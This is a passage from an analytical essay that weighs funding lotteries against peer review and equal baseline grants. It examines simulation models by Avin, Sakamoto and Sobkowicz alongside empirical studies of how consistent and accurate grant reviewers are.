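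The experiment measures how much individual contributions vary, but it doesn't measure how much the whole programme's result depends on luck, which may matter more to a funder. Some of the luck in individual grants averages out over the thousand or so projects that a community finishes on a 150 by 150 grid. Much less of it would average out for a small foundation that awards ten grants.

### Why perfect knowledge lost its lead

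The *best* strategy has the same delay, even though it uses information about the whole landscape. It maximises only the value of the current round, so it doesn't account for how neighbouring projects will affect one another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can support two of three proposals. Two lie on the same hill and are worth 90 and 85. The third lies elsewhere and is worth 60. *best* funds the first two, for an apparent total of 175. If the project worth 90 finishes first and is a major discovery, it halves the value of its neighbours. The second project then yields 42.5, and the total is 132.5. Funding the projects worth 90 and 60 would have yielded 150. A lottery often spreads funding in this way by chance.

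*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, the earlier version of Avin's study, describes a similar problem with *best_visible*. On a small landscape, *best_visible* collected slightly less than *oldboys*, even though it uses more information. Avin tentatively suggested that reviewers gathered researchers around the most promising projects, so that one breakthrough devalued the work of all the others nearby. Researchers under *oldboys* stayed more spread out.

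Major discoveries also lower the ground around them for every later applicant, and *best* produces more of them than a lottery because it selects the highest points. But each discovery raises a new hill, where *best* can immediately select good proposals. The final ranking depends on which effect is stronger. Since the average project under *lotto* is worth little more than a random point, the losses under *best* must have been large for the two rules to perform equally well.

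In the preprint, however, *best* came first on both the small and the large landscape, although all three processes were active there as well. A changing landscape is therefore not enough to cancel the advantage of perfect knowledge. Avin changed several settings between the two versions, including the density of researchers, and the article does not give the amount of value a major discovery removes or how far the loss extends. He published the source code with the article, so other modellers can vary these settings and find out when *best* loses its lead.

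### Why the size of the landscape mattered

The preprint compares four rules on grids of 50 by 50 and 500 by 500 points. On the small grid, *best_visible*, *oldboys* and *lotto* performed about equally well, with *lotto* slightly behind because it ignores past results. On the large grid, *lotto* greatly outperformed the other two. Avin's explanation was that new hills on a large landscape usually appear outside the area reviewers can see, where newcomers chosen at random can reach them but those chosen by the other two rules cannot. On a small landscape, reviewers see a larger share of the map, so they are more likely to spot a new hill.

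This explanation fits the design of the preprint. Avin set the number of researchers to the area of the grid raised to the power of three quarters:

- The small grid has 2,500 points and about 354 researchers, or one for every 7 points. With a vision range of one step, reviewers can see about 72 per cent of the landscape at the start.
- The large grid has 250,000 points and about 11,180 researchers, or one for every 22 points. Reviewers can see about 33 per cent.

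Crowding probably contributed too. If each researcher finishes a project every five years, the community on the small grid finishes about 3,500 projects in fifty years, more than the grid has points. It would use up much of the landscape under almost any funding rule, so the rules would produce similar results. The community on the large grid finishes about 112,000 projects, which is less than half the number of points on that grid.

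The more general explanation in Avin's article cannot account for why the choice of rule mattered only on grids of 100 by 100 and above. He writes that explorers become more important when there is more landscape relative to the size of the community, and that peer review favours more conservative researchers. But by then he had fixed the density at one researcher for every 200 points, so a larger grid has no more landscape per researcher than a smaller one. On every grid in the article, reviewers see about 10 per cent of the landscape at the start, and the community finishes about a twentieth of the projects in fifty years.

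One possible cause is that a larger grid gives reviewers more room to concentrate their grants. A 200 by 200 grid is like four 100 by 100 grids side by side, each with its own hills and researchers. Under *lotto*, joining them makes almost no difference, because each quarter still gets about a quarter of the grants. Under *best_visible*, the funder can move money from quarters with poor visible projects to the quarter with the best ones. That leaves few researchers in the other quarters, where new hills can rise unseen. Part of the preprint's explanation would then still hold at a constant density. Avin prints one map of finished projects for *best_visible* and one for *lotto*, which is not enough to show whether researchers cluster more on larger grids.

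Some of the effect may also come from how the article measures success. At this density, a 50 by 50 grid has about 12 researchers and a 150 by 150 grid has about 112. Totals grow with the number of researchers, so the same percentage lead is about nine times as large in absolute terms on the larger grid. Random variation also averages out better among 112 researchers than among 12, so a lead that is hidden on the small grid could be obvious on the large one, even if the lottery had the same percentage advantage on both. Totals per researcher and the spread between runs would help to separate this from a real effect of size.

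How a funder should apply this result depends on its cause. If size favours lotteries, the funder should consider how broad its topic is. Avin reads the result this way, adding that links between disciplines can join several topics into one very large landscape, while some fields are too narrow for his conclusion to apply. If the cause is density, as the preprint's design suggests, the funder should consider how many promising projects there are for each researcher. A broad field with many researchers may then need a lottery less than a narrow field with few.

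### If discoveries raise hills close to home

Bedessem gives another reason to doubt that new hills rise at random places. He argues that supporters of lotteries overestimate how often exploratory projects are isolated from the rest of science, because a project's interest comes from its dense connections with other theories, techniques and practical aims.

His example is George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on the links between genes and enzymes, published in 1941. They grew the mould *Neurospora* in media that lacked certain nutrients. According to Bedessem, they chose nutrients that also interested food companies, including vitamins, so that their work would help measure vitamins in food. The same experiments mattered to genetics, biochemistry and the food industry.

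If most projects are like this, reviewers from various fields can judge more of the landscape than Avin assumes, and discoveries tend to raise the value of work already linked to them. Both changes would reduce a lottery's advantage. But Bedessem's argument is qualitative and does not establish how many valuable projects are isolated. Connections are also easier to trace after a project has succeeded than when a panel first reads the proposal.

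Avin cautions against basing policy directly on the results of a single idealised model. He hopes models like his can clarify terms such as "merit" and "diversity" and suggest causes to look for in real funding systems. He still recommends funding mechanisms that allow more exploration.

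## Are real reviewers as short-sighted as the model assumes?

In Avin's simulations, the lottery beat peer review when reviewers could judge projects two or three steps from earlier work, but at four steps it was unclear whether the lottery still did better. The case for lotteries therefore depends on how well real reviewers judge unfamiliar proposals. Avin supported his limit of two steps with an experiment at an American medical school, but he appears to have misread how it measured novelty. The experiment offers some evidence that reviewers mark down very unusual proposals, but it does not show how many steps from earlier work a project can be on Avin's grid before reviewers can no longer judge it.

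### The experiment behind the two-step limit

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran the first stage of a real grant competition on diseases of the hormone system. Applicants submitted 150 short, single-author proposals, each putting forward a research hypothesis. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers. About a third had published on these diseases, a third had not but had a co-author who had, and a third had no link to the subject. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, so each proposal received about 14 scores. Authors and reviewers did not know one another's names. The twelve best proposals won $2,500 each.

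To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with terms from the fixed vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical papers. A typical proposal had twelve terms, which form 66 pairs. The researchers calculated the share of each proposal's pairs whose terms had never appeared together in an earlier paper, then ranked the proposals by that share on a scale from 1 to 100.

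Scores rose with novelty among the least novel proposals and fell for the most novel fifth. Boudreau and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the whole range, holding other features constant. On that line, the most novel proposal scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.6).

Avin mistakes the percentile ranks for shares of new terms. In his account, proposals did best when about half of their key terms were new, and scores dropped steeply above 70 per cent. But a proposal at 70 on this scale is more novel than 70 per cent of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that between 0 and 20 per cent of the pairs of terms in each proposal were new. The proposal at rank 70 might then have only 8 per cent new pairs and closely resemble published work. The mistake is easy to make because one table in the paper defines the measure as the share of new terms "expressed as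 a percentile". But single terms could hardly be new, because librarians use the same vocabulary to index published papers.

Avin used these supposed shares to calculate how similar projects two and three steps apart would be. Ranks do not support that calculation, so the experiment cannot show whether the vision range is two steps or four. His remaining argument, that reviewers should see somewhat further than a laboratory can comfortably move, is reasonable but does not specify how many steps.

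### Is the penalty for novelty real?

*Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li 2022), a review of the economics of research grants, cites the experiment as evidence that peer review sometimes filters out the most novel or creative proposals. There are reasons to be more cautious.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they could not randomize how novel each proposal was. Novel proposals may differ from the rest in other ways, so they adjusted for the topic, the author's publication record and the presentation. They had that information only for authors inside the university, which left 689 scores. At 14 scores per proposal, that is about 49 proposals, and the most novel fifth is about ten. The estimated penalty for novelty also depends on these adjustments, since the plain correlation between novelty and score in the study's summary statistics is only −0.03.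 The estimate held when Boudreau and colleagues added further controls, but it still rests on a small number of proposals.

They also did not know how good any proposal really was. They concede that very novel projects may be worth less on average, in which case the low scores would be accurate, but they favour the explanation that experts misunderstand new ideas because they judge them by the standards of familiar ones.

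Even if reviewers are biased, their bias would be milder than that in *best_visible*, where a project outside the visible area has no chance of funding. The earlier example with five candidates shows the difference. D's project was worth 90, but the simulated reviewers could not see it, so they funded A and C for a total of 70. If reviewers could see D's project but undervalued it by a third, they would rate it at 60, still the highest rating in the pool, and fund D and A for a total of 130. D would lose the grant to C, whose project was worth 30, only if the discount exceeded two thirds. A moderately biased panel would therefore still fund outstanding outsiders but reject those who are merely good.

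Avin would have liked to give the reviewers in his model two flaws, random error and prejudice against novelty. Boudreau and colleagues found signs only of the prejudice. Scores were no more widely spread for novel proposals or for reviewers from other specialisms. Reviewers may still make larger errors about novel work, but if so, they tend to err in the same direction.

The model also overstates the consequences of rejection, because rejected researchers leave the simulation for good. Boudreau and colleagues quote an older estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. The rest continue in some form, so a short-sighted panel does less damage in reality than in the simulation.

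### Do reviewers favour their own kind of work?

Gillies complained about the distance between a proposal and its reviewers. A project can be close to much published research and still be unfamiliar to the two people who referee it. Boudreau and colleagues also measured this distance, by comparing the terms in each proposal with those in the reviewer's own papers. Because reviewers were assigned at random, and the same proposal went to near and distant ones, the effect of distance can be separated from the quality of the proposal.

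Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The gap between the closest and most distant reviewers was about one point out of ten, and reviewers with no publications on hormone diseases gave 0.4 points more than those who had some. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. They looked for signs of rivalry, such as extra harshness towards work that was both close and novel, and found none.

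Gillies may still be right that researchers prefer their own approach, although this result seems to contradict that. The experiment did not measure loyalty to an approach, and two scientists can share a topic but disagree about how to study it. The herpes researchers who met Harald zur Hausen with silence in 1972 worked on the cause of cervical cancer, as he did, so they would have counted as close to any proposal of his.

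Hiding the applicants' names probably mattered as well. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Danielle Li's study of committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where reviewers know who has applied and discuss applications together. Li found that applicants who cited members of the committee were more likely to win a grant, and that the committee's decisions on their applications followed a citation-based measure of quality more closely. Members therefore seem to have both favoured work near their own and judged it more accurately.

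### Agreement between reviewers

Much of the criticism of grant review concerns disagreement, which is a separate problem from bias. If a project is worth 90 and three reviewers all value it at 50, they agree perfectly but the funder still fails to fund it. If they value it at 60, 90 and 120, they disagree widely but their average is correct. Averaging over more reviewers can reduce the effect of disagreement, but it does not remove a bias that all of them share.

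Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, examined the scores that 45 panels of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, each with seven to 13 members, gave to 2,705 proposals in 2009. For every proposal, Graves and colleagues repeatedly drew a new set of scores at random from those the panel had given, with repeats allowed, to imitate slightly different panels. They recorded whether the proposal stayed on the same side of the funding line.

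| Original decision | Proposals | Always funded | Sometimes funded | Never funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 620 | 255 | 365 | 0 |
| Rejected | 2,085 | 0 | 423 | 1,662 |

Only 255 of the 620 successful proposals, or 41 per cent, won funding in every draw. The other 59 per cent count as "sometimes funded", but a proposal gets that label even if it missed the line in only one draw, so a second panel would not necessarily have rejected them. But the method only reshuffles the opinions of people who sat in the same room and heard the same two spokespeople for each proposal. Graves and colleagues expect that two independent panels would differ more than their figures suggest.

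An older American study they cite is closer to a direct test. It put 75 funded and 75 rejected National Science Foundation proposals through a second review, and the decision changed for a quarter of them, compared with the half expected from a coin toss.

Panels seem to be better at rejecting proposals than at choosing among the good ones. Four fifths of the rejected Australian proposals did not reach the funding line in any draw. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern in pairs of reviewers, who agreed about whether to fund weak applications in 81 to 82 per cent of cases, but in only 33 to 35 per cent of cases for the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise did not increase agreement. Part of the gap comes from the scale, which counted scores from 1.0 to 1.9 as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 as not, so two reviewers could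 disagree about funding because of a small difference in scores near the top.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications under conditions that copied the NIH's own. They concluded that an application's outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research it proposed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes panel meetings in the same research programme. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, reviewers within a panel largely agreed with one another (0.67), but different panels did not (−0.05).

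Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that all of these applications had already won NIH money, some at once and others after revision. The reviewers were therefore ranking good proposals against one another, which the Australian panels and the pairs of reviewers also struggled to do. The result does not show that NIH reviewers fail to recognise bad applications.

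Reviewers agree much more in some schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts who assessed applications for European research fellowships and training networks. Each proposal usually had three experts, and they largely agreed even before they met to settle a joint score. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the applications were of high quality. If nearly every application is strong, reviewers can give similar marks and still rank the applicants differently, so this kind of agreement is less useful to a funder than it might seem.

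The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It tested whether agreement varied with the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, the research area, the application, the depth of the review and the year. Several of these factors were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small. For example, reviewers of the same gender disagreed somewhat less. These results give funders little reason to expect that choosing or matching reviewers differently would remove disagreement.

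A funder may not want to remove all disagreement among reviewers, because some of it is a sign that they have different kinds of expertise. *Registered report protocol*, a 2025 research plan on the same question, points out that no reviewer has a complete overview of a field and that funders want this variety on a panel.

Reviewers in *best_visible* never disagree, because they share exact knowledge of every visible project. Adding random errors to their scores would have had little effect early in the simulation, when about 14 visible candidates compete for ten grants and most of them win anyway. In a real competition, errors make peer review look worse by wasting some of what reviewers know about familiar work. But they also let through some unfamiliar proposals that a consistent panel would have refused, so real peer review already contains a little of the exploration that Avin wanted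 from a lottery.

### Do scores predict results?

A funder could tolerate disagreement among reviewers if their average score predicted a project's results well. Most of the evidence comes from the NIH, which ranks applications by percentile, so a score of 20 or lower puts an application in the top fifth. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha that compared these scores with what the funded projects produced. They counted the publications that acknowledged a grant within five years, the citations those publications had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. The study covered only funded grants, which could have misled them if officials often funded poorly scored applications for good reasons that the scores did not reflect. Li and Agha considered this risk small because the NIH nearly always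 funds applications in order of score.

An earlier analysis of NIH grants found that better peer review scores went with more citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. Within that group, scores were a poor guide to productivity.

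The two findings are compatible, because a relationship that shows up across a wide range of scores can be too weak to rank proposals that all lie near the top. This fits the evidence on agreement. Which finding matters more to a funder depends on its budget. A funder that can support half of its applicants benefits from reviewers who recognise weak proposals, while one that can support a tenth has to choose within the range that Fang and colleagues studied.

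The *Registered report protocol* quotes a recent literature review's judgement that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". This judgement covers funded projects. Rejected projects usually leave no results to compare, so studies of funded projects cannot count Gillies's Type I errors, the excellent projects that never received money. Azoulay and Li recommend that funders compare the scientists, institutions or fields they support with similar ones they do not, which would fill part of this gap.

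Scores could also predict later citations poorly when reviewers judged the proposals well, because a rival's earlier discovery can change the value of the work after review, as happens in Avin's model. The NIH studies cannot separate such a change from poor judgement, although a funder would respond to the two differently. More reviewers might improve poor judgement, but they could not prevent a rival's discovery.

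Low agreement among reviewers and weak forecasts are better documented than the bias against unfamiliar work, but they concern proposals of all kinds, including conventional ones. The model's *best_visible* represents the bias, and the evidence for it comes largely from one experiment in one medical school. Whether such a bias would justify a random draw, or some other way of supporting unusual projects, is a separate question.

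### Landscapes built from data

Modellers could instead build the measurements into the model from the start. In *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities*, Audrey Harnagel distinguishes models that show how something could happen from models realistic enough to inform a decision. Avin's simulation and its predecessors are of the first kind. Harnagel proposes a middle level, which keeps the simple structure of an abstract model but replaces invented quantities with measured ones. Her example is the publication-based landscape on which lotteries did as well as perfect selection.

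Harnagel concludes from that tie that random allocation deserves pilot studies. The comparison does not support going further and changing policy, because a tie with perfect selection does not show how far real panels fall short of perfect selection. The realism of such a model also depends on how its author interprets the studies used to build it. Avin's use of the novelty ranks shows how easily a measurement can take on a different meaning in a simulation.

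Sobkowicz (2017), in *Utility, Impact, Fashion and Lobbying*, applies data to a different decision. His funder first divides its budget among whole fields of research. The share of a field D depends on the number of researchers N in the field and its attractiveness V:

share of D = V(D) · N(D) / sum of V · N over all fields

A field's attractiveness is the sum of three parts. The first is its usefulness to society, which stays constant. The second is fashion, which appears when the field makes enough major discoveries in a year and fades over the following years if the discoveries stop. The third comes from lobbying, which can succeed if the field has enough senior researchers and at least one breakthrough. Sobkowicz's example of lobbying is graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The European Union committed about $1.3 billion to its main graphene programme, while forecasts put the worldwide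 market for graphene products at about $30 million in 2016.

Since N appears in the formula, a crowded field receives more money but does not have a higher success rate. A higher V raises the success rate, which attracts researchers. Those who fail to win a grant may stay and reapply, or move to a neighbouring field and lose a year while they retrain. Some of those who move choose the most attractive neighbouring field, and the others pick one at random. After several years without a grant, a researcher gives up and a junior one takes their place. In one simulated field, discoveries and then lobbying attracted so many people that it stayed popular for years after the major discoveries ended.

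For the realistic version, Sobkowicz replaced his invented grid with a map of British science. He took 591 sub-disciplines from the records of the UK research councils and linked two of them whenever a funded project listed both. This produced 15,930 links, so each sub-discipline was linked to about 54 others on average, whereas a project on Avin's grid has eight neighbours. The map shows links between fields rather than projects, and many of the links rest on very few grants, but it lends some support to Bedessem's view that research is more densely connected than supporters of lotteries assume. It also fits Avin's remark that a two-dimensional grid exaggerates how easily researchers become trapped.

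The model reproduced two features of the British records. The first is how the number of sub-disciplines falls as their popularity rises, with an exponent of −2.54 in the records and −2.44 in the simulation. The second is an abrupt change around 2012. Before then, almost half of the sub-disciplines had less than one project a year, counting a project that listed two fields as half a project in each. From 2013 the proportion was between 5 and 10 per cent. Sobkowicz could reproduce this change by altering one setting, researchers' willingness to move into fields where nobody is working.

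The model's match with the real funding pattern is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Sobkowicz chose most of the settings to match the initial pattern and set each field's usefulness according to the money it had actually received between 2007 and 2016. A simulated funder that follows those values will spend much as the real one did. Sobkowicz also suggests that the change in 2012 may have come from applicants listing more fields on their proposals after a new government technology strategy, which would have filled the empty sub-disciplines without anyone changing their work.

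The model also has no reviewers in Avin's sense. Within a field, all proposals are equally good and the winners are random, except that senior researchers have better odds, so the model cannot test whether a lottery does better than a panel. It is more useful as a reminder that fashion and lobbying direct money before any panel meets, so a funder can neglect part of the landscape even if its reviewers could judge the work there well.

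Modellers can use records of this kind to set the number of fields, the links between them, the success rate and the spread of reviewers' scores, but not the significance of a project. For that they usually turn to citations. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) notes that citations measure only one aspect of quality, the influence of research on other research, and may measure even that imperfectly. Crowded fields also contain more people who can cite a project, so a model based on citations is likely to overstate the significance of work in those fields. This would make a panel that prefers familiar work seem to choose better than it does.

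Even with a better measure than citations, most of the landscape would have no data, because only completed projects have results. A modeller has to estimate the height of the rest from nearby projects, and these estimates are least reliable far from existing work, where a lottery is supposed to find projects that reviewers miss.

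## Is a lottery better than a small grant for every researcher?

A lottery gives money to a few researchers and nothing to the rest, but a funder could instead divide the same money equally among all of them. In *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, Takahiro Sakamoto compared the two options by simulation. Equal grants led to more discoveries when fewer than about one in five new researchers came from another discipline. Above that level, the lottery led to slightly more.

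Baseline funding is a small, equal, non-competitive allowance for every researcher. Its nearest real equivalent is the block grant, which a government pays to a university without asking for project proposals. Sakamoto's first objection is that Avin's model omits baseline funding, even though such funding shares the main advantages of a lottery: it favours no school of thought and costs little to run. It is also steady, so researchers can plan long projects.

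The second objection is that Avin's model replaces everyone who misses a grant with newcomers at random points on the landscape. Most real newcomers train in an existing laboratory and start with projects similar to its own, so a real lottery might produce much less exploration than *lotto* did.

### Twenty researchers and fifty units of money

Sakamoto's landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 projects with four hills, each 30 units high. Every project also gets a random bonus between 0 and 1, which makes the ground slightly uneven. A hill rises above these bumps only within about ten steps of its summit, so the four hills cover at most 14 per cent of the grid. A researcher who starts at a random point usually has to cross nearly flat ground to reach a hill. Avin's landscape has many more hills and far less flat ground.

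Twenty researchers start at random points, and the funder hands out 50 units in every time step. One unit pays for one project on average, but the number varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution. A researcher with one unit has a 37 per cent chance of finishing no project in a time step, a 37 per cent chance of finishing one, and a 26 per cent chance of finishing more. Researchers climb as in Avin's model, one step for each project, and finishing a project removes 90 per cent of its value. Sakamoto measures success by the share of the landscape's total significance that the community has discovered.

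The funder gives a share p of the money, in equal parts, to the five researchers with the best results in the previous step. It divides the rest equally among n researchers whom it picks at random. Setting n to 5 produces a lottery, and setting it to 20 produces baseline funding, since everybody is then picked. If p is 0.6, for example, the funder spends 30 units on the competition and 20 on the rest:

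| | Lottery | Baseline funding |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive grants | 6 units for each of the top five | 6 units for each of the top five |
| Non-competitive grants | 4 units for each of five random winners | 1 unit for each of the 20 researchers |
| Researchers with no money in that step | About 11 | None |

The competition represents peer review, but it allocates funding by past results, while Avin's *best_visible* allocates it by proposals. Sakamoto argues that this difference matters little because both methods favour topics already known to be valuable. Newcomers have no past results, however, so they depend on the non-competitive money for their first project.

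Researchers leave only after two steps in a row without finishing a project, and a newcomer then takes their place. The influx rate q is the probability that the newcomer comes from another discipline and starts at a random point. Otherwise, the newcomer comes from a laboratory in the field and starts at the same point as a randomly chosen colleague. Avin's model corresponds to q = 1, where every newcomer is an outsider. To support the link between outsiders and novelty, Sakamoto cites studies in which interdisciplinary research tended to be more novel.

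### How the result depends on newcomers

Sakamoto averaged 1,000 runs for each combination of settings, where Avin averaged five. The best competitive share depended on both the influx rate and the form of the non-competitive money:

| Influx rate q | Best p with a lottery | Best p with baseline funding | Which discovers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 in the short term, 0.2 to 0.4 in the long term | Baseline funding, except in the very short run |
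| Between 0 and about 0.2 | Falls from 1 to about 0.5 near q = 0.05, then rises | Rises with q | Baseline funding |
| Above about 0.2 | Rises with q | Rises with q | The lottery, slightly |
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Hardly any difference |

When every newcomer was an outsider, the community needed both competitive and non-competitive funding. With too little competition, it found all the hills early but was slow to work through them, while too much made it slow to find new hills after it had exhausted the ones it knew. It hardly mattered whether the non-competitive money was given by lottery or as a small grant to every researcher, probably because either let some newcomers near an undiscovered hill finish a first project. Their results then won them competitive grants.

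Sakamoto takes this result to confirm Avin's general conclusion that a mix of competitive and non-competitive funding works best. The result does not reproduce the tie Avin found between *lotto* and *triage* on large landscapes, but Sakamoto's main model also leaves out the effects of major discoveries, which Avin's included.

With no outsiders, every unit of money spent on the lottery reduced the total, and competition alone did better. Researchers who lost the draw twice in a row usually left, and their replacements started beside a remaining researcher. The community soon bunched together in a few places, wherever the winners happened to be, whereas competition gathered people around hills, where the ground was at least valuable.

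Baseline funding prevented most of this bunching because few people had to leave. Researchers stayed scattered over the grid, and some eventually reached undiscovered hills. Over the long term, the best policy was to spend 60 to 80 per cent of the money on equal allowances. In the short term, it was better to spend most of the money on researchers who had already reached a hill.

The bunching also depends on whether researchers avoid one another. Sakamoto's simulated researchers climb regardless of who is nearby, but real ones may prefer a project that nobody near them is working on. Alexander and colleagues simulated a "repulsing swarm" of scientists who move away from anyone too close. In half of the runs, a swarm of a hundred found both peaks of the two-hill landscape within 37 rounds, compared with 54 rounds for a hundred mavericks. Sakamoto considers the comparison unfair because swarm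 members sometimes guess the direction of a summit and mavericks never do. Even so, researchers who avoid crowds would probably spread out again after a lottery bunched them together, which would reduce the advantage of baseline funding.

### Do the results survive other settings?

The main results come from one landscape, so Sakamoto repeated the comparison with two and six hills, with wider hills, and with ten competitive grants instead of five. Baseline funding still did better at low influx rates, but its advantage shrank as the hills grew wider, because researchers had less empty ground to cross. The advantage might be even smaller on a landscape like Avin's, which has many hills close together.

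Sakamoto also ran a much longer experiment, in which a new hill appeared at a random place whenever the undiscovered significance fell below a fixed level. After 1,000 steps, when the starting positions no longer mattered, Sakamoto measured the rate of discovery over the next 10,000. Baseline funding did better when q was below about 0.1, and the lottery did slightly better when q was above 0.2.

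In these simulations, replacing baseline funding with a lottery reduced discoveries by more than half in some cases when the influx rate was low, and raised them by less than 15 per cent when it was high. Sakamoto concludes that a funder who does not know the influx rate should choose baseline funding. The argument is sensible, but the largest losses occurred when the competitive share was small, and a funder that used a lottery would be unlikely to choose such a share. A funder may also know something about q, since it can check where its new applicants trained.

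At low influx rates, the lottery's results with the best competitive share look better than they should, because the best policy there was to hold no lottery and spend everything on competition. Newcomers then never received money, so the same five researchers held all the grants for the whole simulation, much as under Avin's *oldboys*. They did fairly well because they happened to be spread out. Moving just 5 per cent of the money to a lottery reduced the rate of discovery from 130 to 86 at q = 0. A real funder could not keep funding the same five people for thousands of steps, so the practical case for baseline funding in a closed discipline is stronger than the comparison of best policies suggests.

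Both kinds of newcomer are also extreme cases. A doctoral student rarely repeats a supervisor's project exactly, and a physicist who moves into biology brings methods from physics, so their starting point isn't random. Most real newcomers probably start somewhere between these extremes. Sakamoto did not test this, so a discipline's real share of outsiders can't be used directly as a value of q.

Sakamoto also allowed all three kinds of funding at once. The best combination nearly always left out either the lottery or the equal allowance, and it did no better than the stronger of the two simpler mixtures.

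### How long does an unsuccessful researcher last?

Sakamoto explains the advantage of baseline funding with a formula for how long a researcher stays if they never win a competitive grant. Let a be the chance that such a researcher finishes no project in a given step. With N researchers, R units of money and n non-competitive grants, this is

a = (1 − n/N) + (n/N) · exp( −(1 − p)R / n )

The first term is the chance of receiving no money. The second is the chance of receiving a grant but still finishing nothing. With N = 20, R = 50 and p = 0.6:

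- Under the lottery, n is 5 and a winner gets 4 units, so a = 0.75 + 0.25 × e⁻⁴ = 0.755.
- Under baseline funding, n is 20 and everyone gets 1 unit, so a = e⁻¹ = 0.368.

Suppose first that a researcher leaves after two idle steps in a row. Let T be the expected number of steps left for someone whose last step was productive, or who has just arrived, and U the number for someone who has just had one idle step. Then

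T = 1 + aU + (1 − a)T

U = 1 + (1 − a)T

Each equation counts the coming step and adds what is expected afterwards. In the second, another idle step means departure, so it adds nothing. Substituting U into the first equation gives T = (1 + a) / a². For any number d of idle steps, the same method gives the expected time before replacement, which Sakamoto calls τ (tau):

τ = (1 − a^d) / ( a^d (1 − a) )

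This is also the average number of coin tosses needed to get d heads in a row, if a is the chance of heads. For a fair coin and two heads, it is six.

With d = 2, the lottery gives τ = 1.755 / 0.570, or about 3 steps. Baseline funding gives τ = 1.368 / 0.135, or about 10 steps. Many of the departures come earlier than these averages. Under the lottery, 57 per cent of these researchers leave after their first two steps without having finished anything, compared with 14 per cent under baseline funding.

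The lottery and baseline funding both pay for an average of one project per researcher in each time step. Under baseline funding, though, a researcher on the plain finishes about ten projects before leaving, compared with about three under the lottery. Each project moves the researcher one step on the grid, so only baseline funding gives them much chance of crossing a wide valley.

The gap depends heavily on the competitive share:

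| Competitive share p | Expected steps under the lottery | Expected steps under baseline funding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 161 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Making the lottery's grants larger barely helps researchers stay, because 15 of the 20 still lose each draw. Awarding more grants does help, and at p = 0.6 an unsuccessful researcher would stay for an expected 4.9 steps if the lottery gave ten grants of 2 units. Sakamoto proves that this expected time always rises with the number of grants, as long as some money is non-competitive.

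The same numbers help to explain why the lottery does slightly better than baseline funding when q is high. At p = 0.6, about 15 researchers at a time have no competitive grant. If they all depend on the non-competitive money, roughly five leave in each step under the lottery and one or two under baseline funding. When one newcomer in five is an outsider, the lottery brings in about one person per step at a random point, compared with one every three or four steps under baseline funding. High turnover is useful when the replacements explore new ground, but it does harm when they start where their colleagues already are.

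The model does not specify how long a step lasts, and its researchers never retire. Ten steps without a competitive grant would be a long but possible stretch of a career if a step lasts one year, but a whole working life if it lasts five, about the length of a grant in Avin's model. The longest times in the table are longer than a career in either case. Adding retirement to the model would therefore reduce the advantage of baseline funding, especially where the allowances are generous.

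### Money that splits and researchers who differ

The comparison assumes that a funder can divide money without loss, so that twenty grants of 1 unit buy as much research as five grants of 4. Sakamoto acknowledges that a very small grant may not pay for any research. Suppose that nobody can start a project with less than 2 units. When the competitive share p is 0.6, the baseline allowance of 1 unit is useless by itself, and everyone without a competitive grant leaves after two steps. The lottery's winners, with 4 units each, can still work. The baseline allowance would be enough to start a project only if the funder cut the competitive share to 0.2, which would raise the allowance to 2 units.

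Large grants may buy less research per unit of money than smaller ones. In *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and found that most studies report diminishing returns once funding passes a certain point. They caution that these studies measure publications and citations and are not randomised trials. Diminishing returns favour baseline funding over a lottery that concentrates the money, but we can infer little from them about how small a grant can be and still be useful. That minimum must vary by field, since a theorist may need only a salary, while a telescope or particle accelerator requires a large sum in one place.

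Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest offering two grant sizes in the same call, one at the current maximum and one at up to half of it, and splitting the budget equally between them. Asking applicants to choose their own amount does not produce this variety, because nearly all of them ask for close to the maximum. Two sizes would spread money more widely than a few large grants, while keeping some grants large enough for expensive work.

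The second assumption is that all researchers are equally able. In reality, a small number of scientists produce a large share of publications and patents, and Gigerenzer and colleagues cite evidence that past performance predicts future potential. They also report the argument that equal grants would discourage the best researchers. These are good reasons to keep a competition, since the one in the model rewards results and would favour able people.

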